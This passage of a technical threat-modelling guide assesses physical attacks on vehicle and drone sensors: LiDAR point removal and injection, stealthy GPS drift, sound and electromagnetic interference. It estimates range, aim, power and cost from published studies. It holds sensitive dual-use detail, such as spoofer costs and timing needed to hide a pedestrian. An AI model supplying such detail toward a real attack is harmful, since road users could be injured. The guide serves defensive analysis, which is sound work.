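Two of these results need careful interpretation. The researchers had no laser suited to the OS1-32's unusual wavelength, so its 28 points reflect their equipment and are poor evidence that the LiDAR resists attack. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, and its removal rate near the centre, where cars and pedestrians appear, was similar to the others'.

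Scattered points can still fool some detectors, so the value of timing randomisation depends on the perception model behind the LiDAR. Sato and colleagues modelled the measured scatter in software and added a fake car to recorded driving data. For five detectors trained on the KITTI dataset, randomisation reduced the attack's average success rate from 80–100% to 16–34%. But when they trained one of those detectors on a different dataset, nuScenes, the attack still succeeded every time. That version could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, which helps it find partly hidden cars but also makes it accept poor forgeries.

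### Removing an object without timing

The crude attack in the last column of the table fires pulses much more often than the LiDAR does, so at least one arrives during nearly every measurement, wherever the LiDAR is in its firing pattern, and overrides the real echo. The measured point moves to a random distance or disappears from the scan. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's wavelength but not its timing, so Sato and colleagues call this attack black-box.

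The attack works despite timing randomisation because it doesn't require synchronisation. In an outdoor test with stationary vehicles, it hid five cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reports that a jammed LiDAR scan is close to random noise, and that a false point looks the same as a real one in the point data. Sato and colleagues suggest that software could detect the attack from the unusual scatter across the whole region. A vehicle may therefore be able to tell that someone is interfering with its LiDAR but still be unable to recover the missing scene from the points.

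Fingerprinting was a much better defence against this attack. On the XT32, random pulses matched the expected spacing only occasionally and removed 2.1% of the points. Sato and colleagues simulated a car running Apollo as it approached a stationary vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour. With the removal rates of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, the car crashed in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres from the stationary vehicle, but it never crashed with the XT32's removal rates.

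The same fingerprinting did little to prevent injection in their model. About 100 false points still got through, enough for most detectors to register a car, so the average success rate fell by only 3%. Hiding a car, by contrast, requires removing nearly all of its points. A threat model that lists pulse fingerprinting as a defence should therefore specify whether the attacker wants to add an object or remove one.

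More complex fingerprints would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a LiDAR divides its power among N pulses per measurement, its range falls to about 1/√N of the single-pulse range. Four pulses instead of one would reduce a range of 120 metres to about 60.

### Coarse timing in place of power

A higher pulse rate should match the fingerprint more often. But a laser firing continuously at a high rate overheats and dims, and the false pulses have to be brighter than the LiDAR's own echoes. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a spoofer that avoids overheating by firing only while the LiDAR is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide. It cools down for the rest of each rotation.

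The attacker only has to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing. Because the LiDAR turns at a steady speed, the attacker can estimate its direction by observing when the beam passes. At ten rotations per second, a timing error of 1 millisecond shifts the estimate by 3.6 degrees, which a slightly wider attack window can cover. The same error in a synchronised injection attack would misplace a point by 150 kilometres. Timing randomisation does not hide the LiDAR's approximate direction, because shifting a pulse by a fraction of a microsecond barely changes where it is aimed.

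Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call this grey-box knowledge. In terms of the four layers, it is partial knowledge of the run-time state. They compared attacks with and without it on two fingerprinted LiDARs, the XT32 and the Hesai AT128, in static tests with the spoofer 2 metres away. They counted the points removed from a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

| Attack on a stationary LiDAR | Hesai AT128 | Hesai XT32 |
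|---|---|---|
| No timing, best result | About 20% | About 20% |
| Coarse timing, 20 degrees wide | 100% | 96% |
| Coarse timing, 60 degrees wide | 90% | 38% |

Knowing when to fire let the attacker use a less powerful laser. A 20-degree window is one-eighteenth of a full rotation, so an attacker who didn't know when to fire would need about 18 times the average laser output to produce the same effect in every direction. The figures for the wider window support this explanation, since the laser had less time to cool as the window grew and the attack became weaker, especially against the XT32, the harder target.

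To get this knowledge, the attacker needs extra equipment that detects the LiDAR's beam. In an outdoor test with a stationary car 12 metres from the XT32, the attack hid the car from Apollo's detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The few failures occurred when the spoofer failed to detect the beam and did not fire. This problem was more serious in tests with a moving vehicle.

On a third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360, the crude attack could remove all the points in the test region without any timing. The researchers attribute this to a less strict fingerprint check. A datasheet that lists fingerprinting is therefore weak evidence of protection, and a robustness test should measure how the particular model performs. If the LiDAR rotates at a steady speed, the test should also include an attacker who knows its direction, since removal on the XT32 rose from 2.1% to 96% in the later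 study.

### A GPS attack without a model of the drone

A drone's autopilot can detect a falsified GPS position because its estimator compares GPS with the other sensors. In *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can avoid detection without a model of the drone's dynamics, sensor fusion or controller.

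The main condition is that the drone and its autopilot together are incrementally exponentially stable. Take two copies of the system that start in different states, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and then experience identical disturbances and commands. The difference between them at time t has to satisfy

‖x(t, ξ₁) − x(t, ξ₂)‖ ≤ κ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖λ⁻ᵗ, with κ and λ greater than 1.

The difference shrinks exponentially, so the system's starting state has less and less effect on its behavior. This is normally useful in an autopilot, which has to recover from a gust of wind.

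The proof relies on this property. A GPS error that grows at a constant rate affects the autopilot in the same way as a small difference in the drone's initial velocity. The autopilot corrects for it, and the reported flight soon matches the planned one while the real drone moves steadily off course. This effect does not depend on the drone's mass or controller settings.

Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's rate of correct alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by more than ε. A slower drift leaves less evidence but takes longer to have an effect. Halving the drift rate cuts their upper bound on the statistical difference between attacked and normal readings to a quarter and roughly doubles the time to reach a large deviation.

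In a simulation, a drone flew around a square with 100-metre sides while under attack. It finished 10 metres from its intended endpoint, while its own position estimate followed the planned route. Over 5,000 runs, two common anomaly detectors raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it.

The attack is black-box with respect to the perception and control software, but the proof assumes that the attacker can make the GPS reading differ from the drone's true position by any chosen error from the first moment. A radio spoofer makes the receiver report a particular position, so to produce a chosen error it would probably have to track the real drone closely and take over from the genuine satellite signals without causing a jump. Doing this requires good knowledge of the drone's state at run time. An attacker who had compromised the connection between the receiver and the autopilot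 could add the error directly, but would need a different kind of access.

The modelled drone has only an IMU and GPS. An optical-flow sensor would measure its speed over the ground independently and might reveal the drift, if the drift were fast enough to distinguish from the sensor's own error.

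## Working out range, aim and signal power

An attacker who knows exactly how a sensor works can still fail if the signal misses or arrives too weak. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks through physical signals, gives two requirements for success. The sensor has to accept the signal as plausible input, and that input has to change what the system does. Range, aim and power largely determine whether the sensor accepts the signal, and a short calculation often shows whether an attack could work at the distance a paper claims.

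### How signals weaken with distance

A signal that spreads freely covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. At twice the distance a receiver collects a quarter of the power, and at ten times the distance a hundredth. An attacker who moves from distance d₁ to d₂ and wants the same effect therefore needs more power, by the factor

P₂ / P₁ = (d₂ / d₁)².

Engineers usually write power ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times the power and 20 dB means a hundred times. Doubling the distance reduces the received power by about 6 dB.

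This rule helps the attacker against sensors that emit a signal, because that signal travels to an object and back while the attacker's travels one way. Suppose a LiDAR pulse hits a wall 20 metres away, and the wall scatters all the light evenly over a half-sphere. By the time the light returns to the LiDAR, it has spread over 2π × 20², or about 2,500, square metres. An attacker's beam that is 60 centimetres wide at the LiDAR covers 0.28 square metres. If both pulses have the same energy, the attacker's arrives about 9,000 times as strong. A real wall also absorbs some of the light, which increases the difference.

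An attacker's advantage against radar grows with distance. The echo from a small object weakens on both legs of the trip, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance. If the attacker and the object are both twice as far away, the echo drops to a sixteenth of its strength, while the attacker's signal drops only to a quarter because it travels one way.

A laser attacker can give up some of this advantage for a wider beam, which is easier to keep on the target. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2024, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues measured how weak the light could get before it stopped removing points from a LiDAR scan. They chose a beam 60 centimetres wide, the widest that still worked well. Doubling the width would have cut the intensity to a quarter.

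### Eye safety

Eye safety limits a LiDAR's laser power, and therefore the strength of the echo that an attacker has to outshine. Attackers can ignore eye safety, so a threat model should not rely on it to limit the power of a malicious laser.

Eye safety does matter for experiments. In their 2025 road test, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues gave protective goggles to everyone the laser might hit, but their paper does not say whether the beam would have been safe without them. The risk depends heavily on where a person stands. A pupil 7 millimetres wide admits about 1/7,300 of the light in an even beam 60 centimetres across, but about 1/50 if the beam is 5 centimetres across, as it might be close to the device. A study should report the exposure both near the device and where the beam is wide, since an attack that endangers passers-by suits fewer attackers than one that nobody notices.

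### Extending a sound attack to 50 metres

The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for disturbing motion sensors with sound was 7.7 metres. This matches a measurement on a phone in *Injected and Delivered* (2018), a study of attacks on the motion sensors in consumer devices. To get the same effect at 50 metres, an attacker would need (50 / 7.7)², or about 42 times the power. The original experiments used a 50-watt amplifier, so the attacker would need about 2,100 watts.

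That figure leaves out absorption by the air, which is severe for ultrasound. With an assumed loss of 0.5 dB per metre, realistic for sound just above human hearing, the extra 42.3 metres would add another 21 dB of loss, requiring about 130 times the power. Together, the two factors multiply the power needed by roughly 5,500.

The 7.7 metres was also the farthest distance at which the gyroscope's output visibly changed. According to *Injected and Delivered*, deliberate control works at about a third to a half of the maximum distance, or 2.6 to 3.9 metres here. Extending that control to 50 metres would take about 170 to 380 times the power, again not counting absorption.

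An attacker can save electrical power by focusing the sound. In theory, eight identical speakers playing in phase reach eight times as far as one speaker and use eight times the power. A single speaker would need 64 times the power to reach that far. But focused sound covers a smaller area, so the attacker has to aim more carefully.

Range also varies widely between devices. The attack's maximum range was between 0.4 and 7.7 metres on the six phones in the study, and 7.8 metres on a small balancing robot. Some sensors barely respond. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* tested 15 kinds of gyroscope and found resonant frequencies in only seven. One of the paper's two target drones crashed in all 20 trials.

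Time may be a bigger obstacle than power. In *Injected and Delivered*, the researchers usually spent 10 to 60 seconds adjusting the sound by hand while watching the target react. The scooters they attacked stayed in place, with their wheels off the ground. The roadside attacker in the earlier example has 3.6 seconds, during which the car keeps moving away from the beam.

### Satellite signals

GNSS is the opposite case. Satellite signals reach the ground at about −125 to −130 dBm (0 dBm is one milliwatt), which is less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, so an attacker 1 kilometre away is 20,000 times closer, and a signal sent at the same power would arrive 400 million times as strong.

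Lack of power therefore seldom stops a GNSS attacker who has a clear line of sight to the antenna. Spoofers have more difficulty making the forged signals agree with one another and, for a smooth takeover, with the vehicle's true position. Too much power can expose the attack, since a receiver can check for implausibly strong signals.

### Aiming at a moving car

An aiming error of 1 degree moves a laser beam about 1.7 metres to the side at 100 metres. To work out how hard it is to stay on target, take a car that travels at speed v along a straight road and passes the attacker at a sideways distance h. When the car is at a straight-line distance r, its direction as seen by the attacker changes at a rate of

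ω = v h / r²

in radians per second. The table applies this to a car at 60 kilometres per hour (16.7 metres per second) that passes 2 metres away. The third column gives the error at which the centre of a 60-centimetre beam is 30 centimetres off target. The last gives the delay that would cause this error if the attacker did nothing to predict the car's motion.

| Distance to the car | Change of direction per second | Largest aiming error | Largest delay |
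|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 0.2° | 0.16° | 1.0 s |
| 50 m | 0.8° | 0.34° | 0.45 s |
| 20 m | 4.8° | 0.86° | 0.18 s |
| 10 m | 19° | 1.7° | 0.09 s |

The attacker needs to aim precisely at long range and respond quickly at short range. A car takes about 5.4 seconds, or 54 scans at ten per second, to approach from 110 to 20 metres, and the device turns by less than 5 degrees to follow it. This makes an approaching car a much easier target than its speed suggests. Aiming becomes difficult as the car passes, when its direction changes by almost 480 degrees per second.

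An attack that has to continue while the car passes is easier to aim from farther off the road. At 12 metres from the car's path, the peak rate at which the spoofer must turn to follow the car falls to about 80 degrees per second. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) placed the spoofer 10 to 15 metres from the path and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three localisation programs. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough for a vehicle to touch the lane line on a local road. Their threat model assumes a vehicle that locates itself by LiDAR alone, while the follow-up by Nagata and colleagues assumes a target that also has an IMU.

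### The 2025 road test

Before 2024, researchers had attacked the LiDAR of a moving vehicle only at very low relative speeds. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate, but the vehicle was driving at 5 kilometres per hour. In another experiment, the spoofer travelled alongside the target, so their relative speed was zero. Suzuki and colleagues then raised the speed to 35 kilometres per hour, starting the attack from about 45 metres away. At distances over 10 metres, they removed more than 90% of a pedestrian's points in 90.6% of scans.

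Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended this to 60 kilometres per hour and a starting distance of 110 metres, with a spoofer that cost about $2,300, excluding laboratory instruments. The spoofer first had to find the LiDAR. Software that searched ordinary camera images found it every time at 5 metres and never at 10. Looking for the LiDAR's own infrared light worked at least 90% of the time at 20 metres, the longest distance in that test, for all three LiDAR models. A motor then kept two parallel laser beams on the target.

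The researchers rented a private road and put the spoofer and a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane, with the pedestrian 10 metres closer to the approaching car. A human drove the car, with the LiDAR on its roof, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour. An attack counted as successful in a scan if the detection software failed to report the pedestrian. The spoofer started at up to 110 metres, but the success rates cover only the last 70 metres before the pedestrian, by which point the car had reached its intended speed.

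They tested two removal attacks. The cruder one, which needs no timing, targeted the Livox Horizon, a LiDAR with timing randomisation. The other used grey-box timing knowledge against the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. The table shows the results at 60 kilometres per hour beside how often the same software missed the pedestrian with no attack. The author calculated these miss rates by subtracting the published detection rates from 100%.

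| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, missed anyway | AT128, attacked | AT128, missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong. Between 20 and 40 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian when there was no attack, but almost never did during an attack. Higher speed did not weaken the attack, so the aiming stayed accurate.

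Against the fingerprinted AT128, the attack had a clear effect beyond 30 metres but no visible effect at 20 to 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% without it. Results at the other five speeds were similar, with miss rates of 40% to 50% under attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at short range to missed detections of the LiDAR's beam, as in their stationary test. They do not compare the success rates with the miss rates in normal driving.

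The samples are small. At 60 kilometres per hour a car crosses a 10-metre band in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans per second four drives yield only about 24 scans per band. The published rates without an attack are also not broken down by speed. In the closest band the software missed the pedestrian less often under attack. The attack is unlikely to have helped, so the drives probably differed in other ways too. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 100% and 0% at 50 to 70 metres is far too large for small samples or differences between drives to explain.

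Distance matters because the car needs room to stop. The paper gives a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres per hour, and the researchers note in their conference slides that this excludes the distance covered before braking starts. Each second of delay adds 16.7 metres. If the car takes one second to react, it has to detect the pedestrian from about 37 metres away. The evidence against the AT128 is stronger at that distance than at 20 metres.

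The attack on the Horizon removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres with two beams, but only 63% with a single beam of the same width. The researchers estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95% to fool the detector completely, so the single beam would probably have failed.

They also injected a fake wall into the scans of the older VLP-32c at 60 kilometres per hour. The average number of false points peaked at 1,016 when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, and fell to 248 at 50 to 60 metres. The same model had recorded 9,711 false points in stationary tests in 2023. The set-ups differed, but the lower counts at speed suggest how much a bench result can overstate what an attacker achieves on the road.

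### When the software drives

A human drove the car in these high-speed tests, so the LiDAR data did not affect how it moved. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues therefore added closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's own software drives using the attacked sensor data. They used a small automated vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving system.

For the removal attack, the researchers parked an inflatable car the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of it. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 kilometres per hour, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle travelled at up to 15 kilometres per hour, the most the road allowed. It stopped in front of a fake wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The paper gives no success rate for either test.

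These were the first physical closed-loop tests of LiDAR spoofing, and they show that an attack can work end to end against a real driving system. But the system was driving slowly and used an older LiDAR without timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting. The researchers infer from two separate experiments that a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible. No test combined high speed with software control.

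Several conditions made the tests easier for the attacker:

- The road was straight and flat.
- The attacker knew the LiDAR's height and set the spoofer to match, so the device only had to turn sideways.
- No other traffic blocked the beam.
- The vehicle had one LiDAR for the attacker to track.

The flat road matters because even a slight slope can make the beam miss. If the road rises by 1% over 100 metres, the LiDAR is 1 metre higher than expected, which puts it outside a 60-centimetre beam. The researchers argue that fast roads are usually flat and that vertical tracking would not be difficult to add, but they have not demonstrated such tracking at this range.

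Hallyburton and Pajic say laser spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction. The road test weakens the argument about aim, at least on a road like the one tested, and the crude removal attack needs no timing. The attacker must still keep the attack going, and Zhang and colleagues add that a removal attack must also happen close to the target to cause a collision. The same data are useful to defenders, and *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, also covers ways to detect the attack.

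### Electromagnetic attacks

Radio interference can disturb a LiDAR without hitting its lens, because the wiring inside acts as an antenna. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five LiDAR models. They removed points on all five, but only some of the points on the three that mark their pulses. They could also shift points by up to about 10 centimetres on four models, but this did little harm to the detection software they tested.

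The antenna attack is far easier to aim than a laser attack. With the antenna 1 metre from a VLP-16 LiDAR, it still hid a car when the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side or 40 degrees too high or low. Part of that tolerance comes from the short distance, since a laser beam 60 centimetres wide would also allow an error of about 17 degrees at 1 metre. Within 1.5 metres of the LiDAR, the attack worked from any direction. Its longest range was 5.5 metres, which it reached only when the attacker was almost in line with the hidden car.

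Jin and colleagues then tried the attack on a VLP-16 on a car driving below 10 kilometres per hour, with a person aiming the antenna by hand. When the attacker followed the target in another car, the attack hid the attacker's car in 87.2% of 500 scans. When the attacker was in a parked car and the target turned within 4 metres, the attack succeeded in 83.5% of 200 scans. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car passing 2 metres from the antenna would be within 4 metres of it for only 0.4 seconds, or about four scans, so at that speed the method suits an attacker who drives alongside.

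Two older models shut down completely and stayed off until someone restarted them. The attack worked only at 30 centimetres for one and 50 centimetres for the other, but it needs no tracking. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use it on a car waiting at a red light.

The main experiments used a signal generator and an amplifier worth a combined $52,000, much more than the laser spoofer. This equipment was used partly to search for each LiDAR's weak points. A $168 set-up later achieved everything on the VLP-16 except injecting false points, so repeating an attack may take far less money than first demonstrating it.

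Range is harder to increase. Going from 5.5 to 30 metres would take about 30 times the power, or 1,500 watts instead of the amplifier's 50. A more directional antenna would reduce the power needed, but the attacker would then have to aim it.

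## Counting size, weight and cost

An attacker's budget can be estimated by listing everything that has to be present during the attack, including the laptop and the batteries, and adding up the prices, weights, volumes and power draws. A second list covers what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a sensor to practise on. The prices given in papers tend to cover only the first list, and some cover only part of it.

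### Two scales for grading equipment

The surveys by Xu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both grade how practical an attack is, but they divide up the equipment differently.

| | Xu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $100; $100–1,000; over $1,000 | Under $100; $100–1,000; $1,000–5,000; $5,000–10,000; over $10,000 |
| Size | Smaller or larger than a mug | Hand-held; backpack; fixed installation |
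| Range | Under or over 5 m | Up to 0.1 m; 1 m; 5 m; 10 m; over 10 m |
| Weight and power draw | Not graded | Not graded |

The top price band in the first scale is wide enough to include LiDAR spoofers at a few thousand dollars, radar spoofers at more than $10,000 and satellite simulators at up to $50,000. A device that fits in a backpack and one as big as a computer server both count as "larger than a mug", although only the backpack device suits an attacker on foot. The second scale separates these cases.

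Grades can also mix figures from different devices. For sound attacks on gyroscopes, Xu and colleagues give a cost of $100–1,000, citing a $320 signal generator. They give a range of more than 5 metres, citing 37.58 metres from *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*. In that study, the speaker that brought the drone down was 10 centimetres from the gyroscope, and the researchers calculated that it would work from up to about 17 centimetres away.

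The 37.58-metre range is also calculated. It assumes a commercial long-range loudspeaker that produces 140 dB at 1 metre, and it ignores absorption by the air. The small speaker's 113 dB at 10 centimetres corresponds to 93 dB at 1 metre, so the larger speaker's sound is about 50,000 times as intense at the same distance. Xu and colleagues give no price for the larger speaker. None of these studies has demonstrated a range of tens of metres with equipment costing a few hundred dollars, though someone who read only the grades might conclude that this is possible.

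Their grades for 3D-printed objects that fool a LiDAR have a similar problem, because the cost grade is based on the printer and the size grade on the object. An attacker who orders the print from a shop would pay less, and one who prints it at home does not have to carry the printer.

### What sound, lasers and radio interference require

Xiao and colleagues' survey shows how much equipment differs between kinds of attack. It covers only signals outside a sensor's intended range, so it excludes LiDAR spoofing, which uses the same kind of signal that a LiDAR normally receives.

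| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Longest range | Cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | Black-box | About 20 m | Mostly under $1,000 | Mostly hand-held or backpack |
| Sound at motion sensors | White-box | 7.7 m | Varies | Often fixed, because of the amplifier |
| Laser at cameras and other optical sensors | Black-box | Over 10 m | Under $100 for the cheapest | Hand-held, but usually on a fixed mount at long range |
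| Radiated electromagnetic interference | White-box | Mostly within 10 cm | Often over $10,000 | Mostly fixed |
| Interference through a cable | White-box | Over 10 m | Hundreds to many thousands of dollars | Hand-held to fixed |

The cheap long-range laser attack only blinds the camera. Lasers can also inject false signals into microphones, but that equipment typically costs $1,000–5,000. Radiated interference requires large, expensive equipment and works only at short range, so a threat model that includes it needs a good reason to assume the attacker could bring so much equipment so close.

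These prices are for the equipment researchers used, which may be far more than an attacker needs. Xiao and colleagues point out that many experiments rely on laboratory generators and amplifiers with functions the attack never uses. In an extreme case, the equipment cost for Jin and colleagues' electromagnetic attack on LiDARs fell from $52,000 to $168.

### One LiDAR spoofer, three prices

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report a total cost of $2,300 for the roadside system that hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR moving at 60 kilometres per hour. That figure excludes the laboratory instruments and laptop they used to run it, which were worth another $11,400. They note that a cheaper device could replace the most expensive instrument with "a certain level of engineering efforts", which would cut the combined cost from about $13,700 to about $7,300.

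| What the total includes | Total | Band in Xu and colleagues' scale | Band in Xiao and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoofer without instruments or laptop | $2,300 | Over $1,000 | $1,000–5,000 |
| Everything, with the cheaper substitute | About $7,300 | Over $1,000 | $5,000–10,000 |
| Everything, as tested | About $13,700 | Over $1,000 | Over $10,000 |

The same attack therefore falls into one of three bands on the finer scale, depending on what the total includes. The $2,300 figure is the least useful for a threat model because the equipment it covers was not enough to carry out the attack.

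Which of the other two figures to use depends on the argument. A researcher who claims that an attack is affordable should quote $13,700, the price of the set-up that worked. A developer who wants to rule out the attack as too expensive should use $7,300 or less, since an attacker may find further savings or already own the laptop. But the $7,300 figure is only an estimate, whereas Jin and colleagues built and tested their $168 version, so theirs is much better evidence of what a poor attacker could do.

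Attacking a vehicle with several LiDARs may cost more, because the system tracks only one at a time. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest using several systems at once. Two complete systems would cost about $27,400, or slightly less if they shared a laptop. The researchers think one system might be enough, because LiDARs on the same vehicle tend to scan separate areas to avoid interfering with each other.

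### What less than $60 bought in 2015

In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) attacked a driver-assistance camera and a LiDAR with what they describe as commodity hardware costing less than $60. A laser pointer blinded the camera. When they showed the camera dashcam footage on a tablet, the laser stopped it from reporting the car ahead.

The researchers first attacked the LiDAR by receiving its pulses and relaying them back. The LiDAR was facing a wall 1 metre away, and the relayed pulses made false echoes appear at 20 and 50 metres. This showed that the LiDAR could not distinguish its own pulses from copies. Delays in the cables and circuits prevented false echoes from appearing closer than 20 metres.

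The researchers added two laboratory pulse generators to control the distance. They give no price for these, and the $60 can hardly include them. The generators let them make copies of the wall appear at chosen distances, and the LiDAR's built-in tracker classified the copies as large unknown objects or sometimes as cars. But it tracked them poorly, and took one copy for three different objects in less than half a second.

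The researchers did all of this indoors. They ran no range tests on the LiDAR and expected that a longer range would require more light detectors, which would cost more. Aiming at the camera would also be difficult on the road, since the laser beam was about 1.5 millimetres wide and the lens about 5 millimetres. The low price is therefore good evidence that an echo could be forged cheaply on that LiDAR, but little evidence of what attacking a moving car would cost. Much of the equipment in the 2025 system was used to find the LiDAR, follow it and reach it from far away.

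### Satellite spoofers from $100 to $50,000

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, built a portable GPS spoofer for $223. They tested it on a phone in another parked car:

- At 10 to 40 metres, it took over the phone's position every time.
- At 50 metres, it failed in 20% of attempts.
- At 60 metres, it always failed.

The takeover took 35 to 62 seconds on average, and three cars parked between the spoofer and the target made little difference. In a separate test, the spoofer kept control for 15 minutes while the target car drove in circles about 15 metres away at 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour).

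For that price, the attacker can carry out an abrupt takeover, in which a stronger false signal makes the receiver lose the real one. A smooth takeover avoids a suspicious jump in signal strength, but the spoofer has to track the real signals and match them at the target's location. Zeng and colleagues say this requires costly specialised hardware, so the stealthy GPS drift described earlier would probably cost more than $223.

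In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe the $223 device as pen-sized and say it worked against autonomous vehicles. In the original study, the pen was a scale reference for a device that fits in a small box, and the target was a phone. A threat model that copied the survey's description would understate the equipment's size and wrongly credit it with a successful attack on autonomous vehicles.

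At the high end, Xu and colleagues price complete digital simulators at $20,000–50,000. These are the size of a computer server and, depending on the model, reproduce 10 to 64 satellite signals at once, sometimes from several satellite systems. But an attacker may not need one. *Drift with Devil* (2020) reports that spoofers able to track more than ten satellites and transmit as many false signals cost about as much as a laptop. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) puts the hardware for a basic attack at less than $100, thanks to cheap programmable radios and open-source software. Price is therefore a weak reason to exclude GNSS spoofing from a threat model, unless the attack depends on an expensive simulator.

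### How power and weight affect aim

Increasing an attack's range usually has several drawbacks for the attacker. According to Xiao and colleagues, increasing the signal power makes the equipment larger and more expensive and puts the attacker at greater risk of injury. With ultrasound, it can also create audible noise that reveals the attack.

An attack can need far more power than any backpack battery could supply. The earlier estimate for disturbing a motion sensor with ultrasound from 50 metres, for example, is about 275,000 watts when absorption by the air is included.

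Weight matters most when the device has to turn. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used two lasers side by side and noted that more lasers would cover a larger area but could slow the aiming system. They also decided against using a high-resolution camera and a telephoto lens to find the LiDAR, partly because of the weight and price.

A simple calculation shows why a wider row of lasers is a problem. Suppose two identical modules of mass m are mounted on either side of the turning axis, each at a distance r from it. Their moment of inertia, which measures resistance to changes in rotation, is 2mr². Adding a module at each end of the row, at a distance of 3r, gives

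2mr² + 2m(3r)² = 20mr².

Doubling the number of modules makes the row ten times as hard to accelerate. With the same motor, turning through a given angle from rest takes about 3.2 times as long (√10). The real increase would be smaller because the frame and camera also contribute to the inertia.

The delay matters more when the car is close. Even a heavy device might keep up with a distant approaching car, but it would struggle as the car passed close by. A stronger motor would help, but it would cost more, draw more power and probably weigh more.

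### Costs that the price leaves out

An attacker needs a sensor to study before the attack. Petit and colleagues thank two companies for access to the equipment, so their $60 figure excludes a sensor that an outsider might have to buy. An attacker who wants to test the effect on driving software may need a whole vehicle.

Skilled time can cost more than the equipment. The 2025 LiDAR study has nine authors and builds on two earlier work-in-progress papers. In an invented but fairly modest example, an engineer on $100,000 a year who repeated the work in six months would add $50,000 in salary to the $13,700 of equipment. The attacker pays this salary only once, however, and published designs or software can reduce it. GPS spoofing takes less skilled time because open-source programs already generate the signals.

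Failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is a/p. For example, if an attempt costs $500 in travel and time and succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $2,500 on average. Rehearsals can be expensive too. In *Rocking Drones*, crashes broke parts of the drone and the researchers had to recalibrate it each time, which limited the number of flight tests.

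The risk of getting caught grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt carries an independent 5% chance of arrest, the chance over five attempts is about 23%. That may be unacceptable to an attacker with a salaried job but may not matter to one working from abroad for a hostile state.

Researchers take legal precautions that an attacker might not. Zeng and colleagues obtained a temporary permit from the local radio regulator in Chengdu and worked in an empty car park after midnight. Petit and colleagues chose cameras and LiDAR partly because attacking radar or satellite navigation in the Netherlands would have required a radio licence. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues rented a private road. A criminal could skip the permits and the rent, but would have to rehearse where someone might notice.

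Restrictions on sales may not stop an attacker either. *Drift with Devil* notes that selling GPS spoofers is illegal in the United States, but that people can build them cheaply from ordinary components. The penalty for using a spoofer probably deters attackers more than the difficulty of getting one.

### Can a drone carry the equipment?

A drone could help an attacker by following a vehicle or hovering near another drone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a drone could carry their GPS spoofer behind a car, and *Rocking Drones* proposes using a drone with a speaker to approach the victim drone in flight. Neither study tested an attack from a drone. Xu and colleagues note that a drone can carry the small projectors and laser pointers that fool cameras, but this doesn't show that it could carry heavier equipment.

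To judge whether a drone could carry a device, an analyst needs its mass and power draw. For a multirotor drone with fixed rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly with total weight to the power of 1.5. If a drone of mass M hovers on P₀ watts and its battery holds E watt-hours, then with a device of mass m that draws p watts it can hover for about

t = E / (P₀(1 + m/M)^1.5 + p) hours.

A hypothetical 2-kilogram drone that hovers on 300 watts and has a 125-watt-hour battery can hover for 25 minutes without a load, but for less than 14 minutes with a 1-kilogram load. If the load also draws 100 watts from the drone's battery, the time falls to 11.5 minutes, which must also cover the flight to the target and back.

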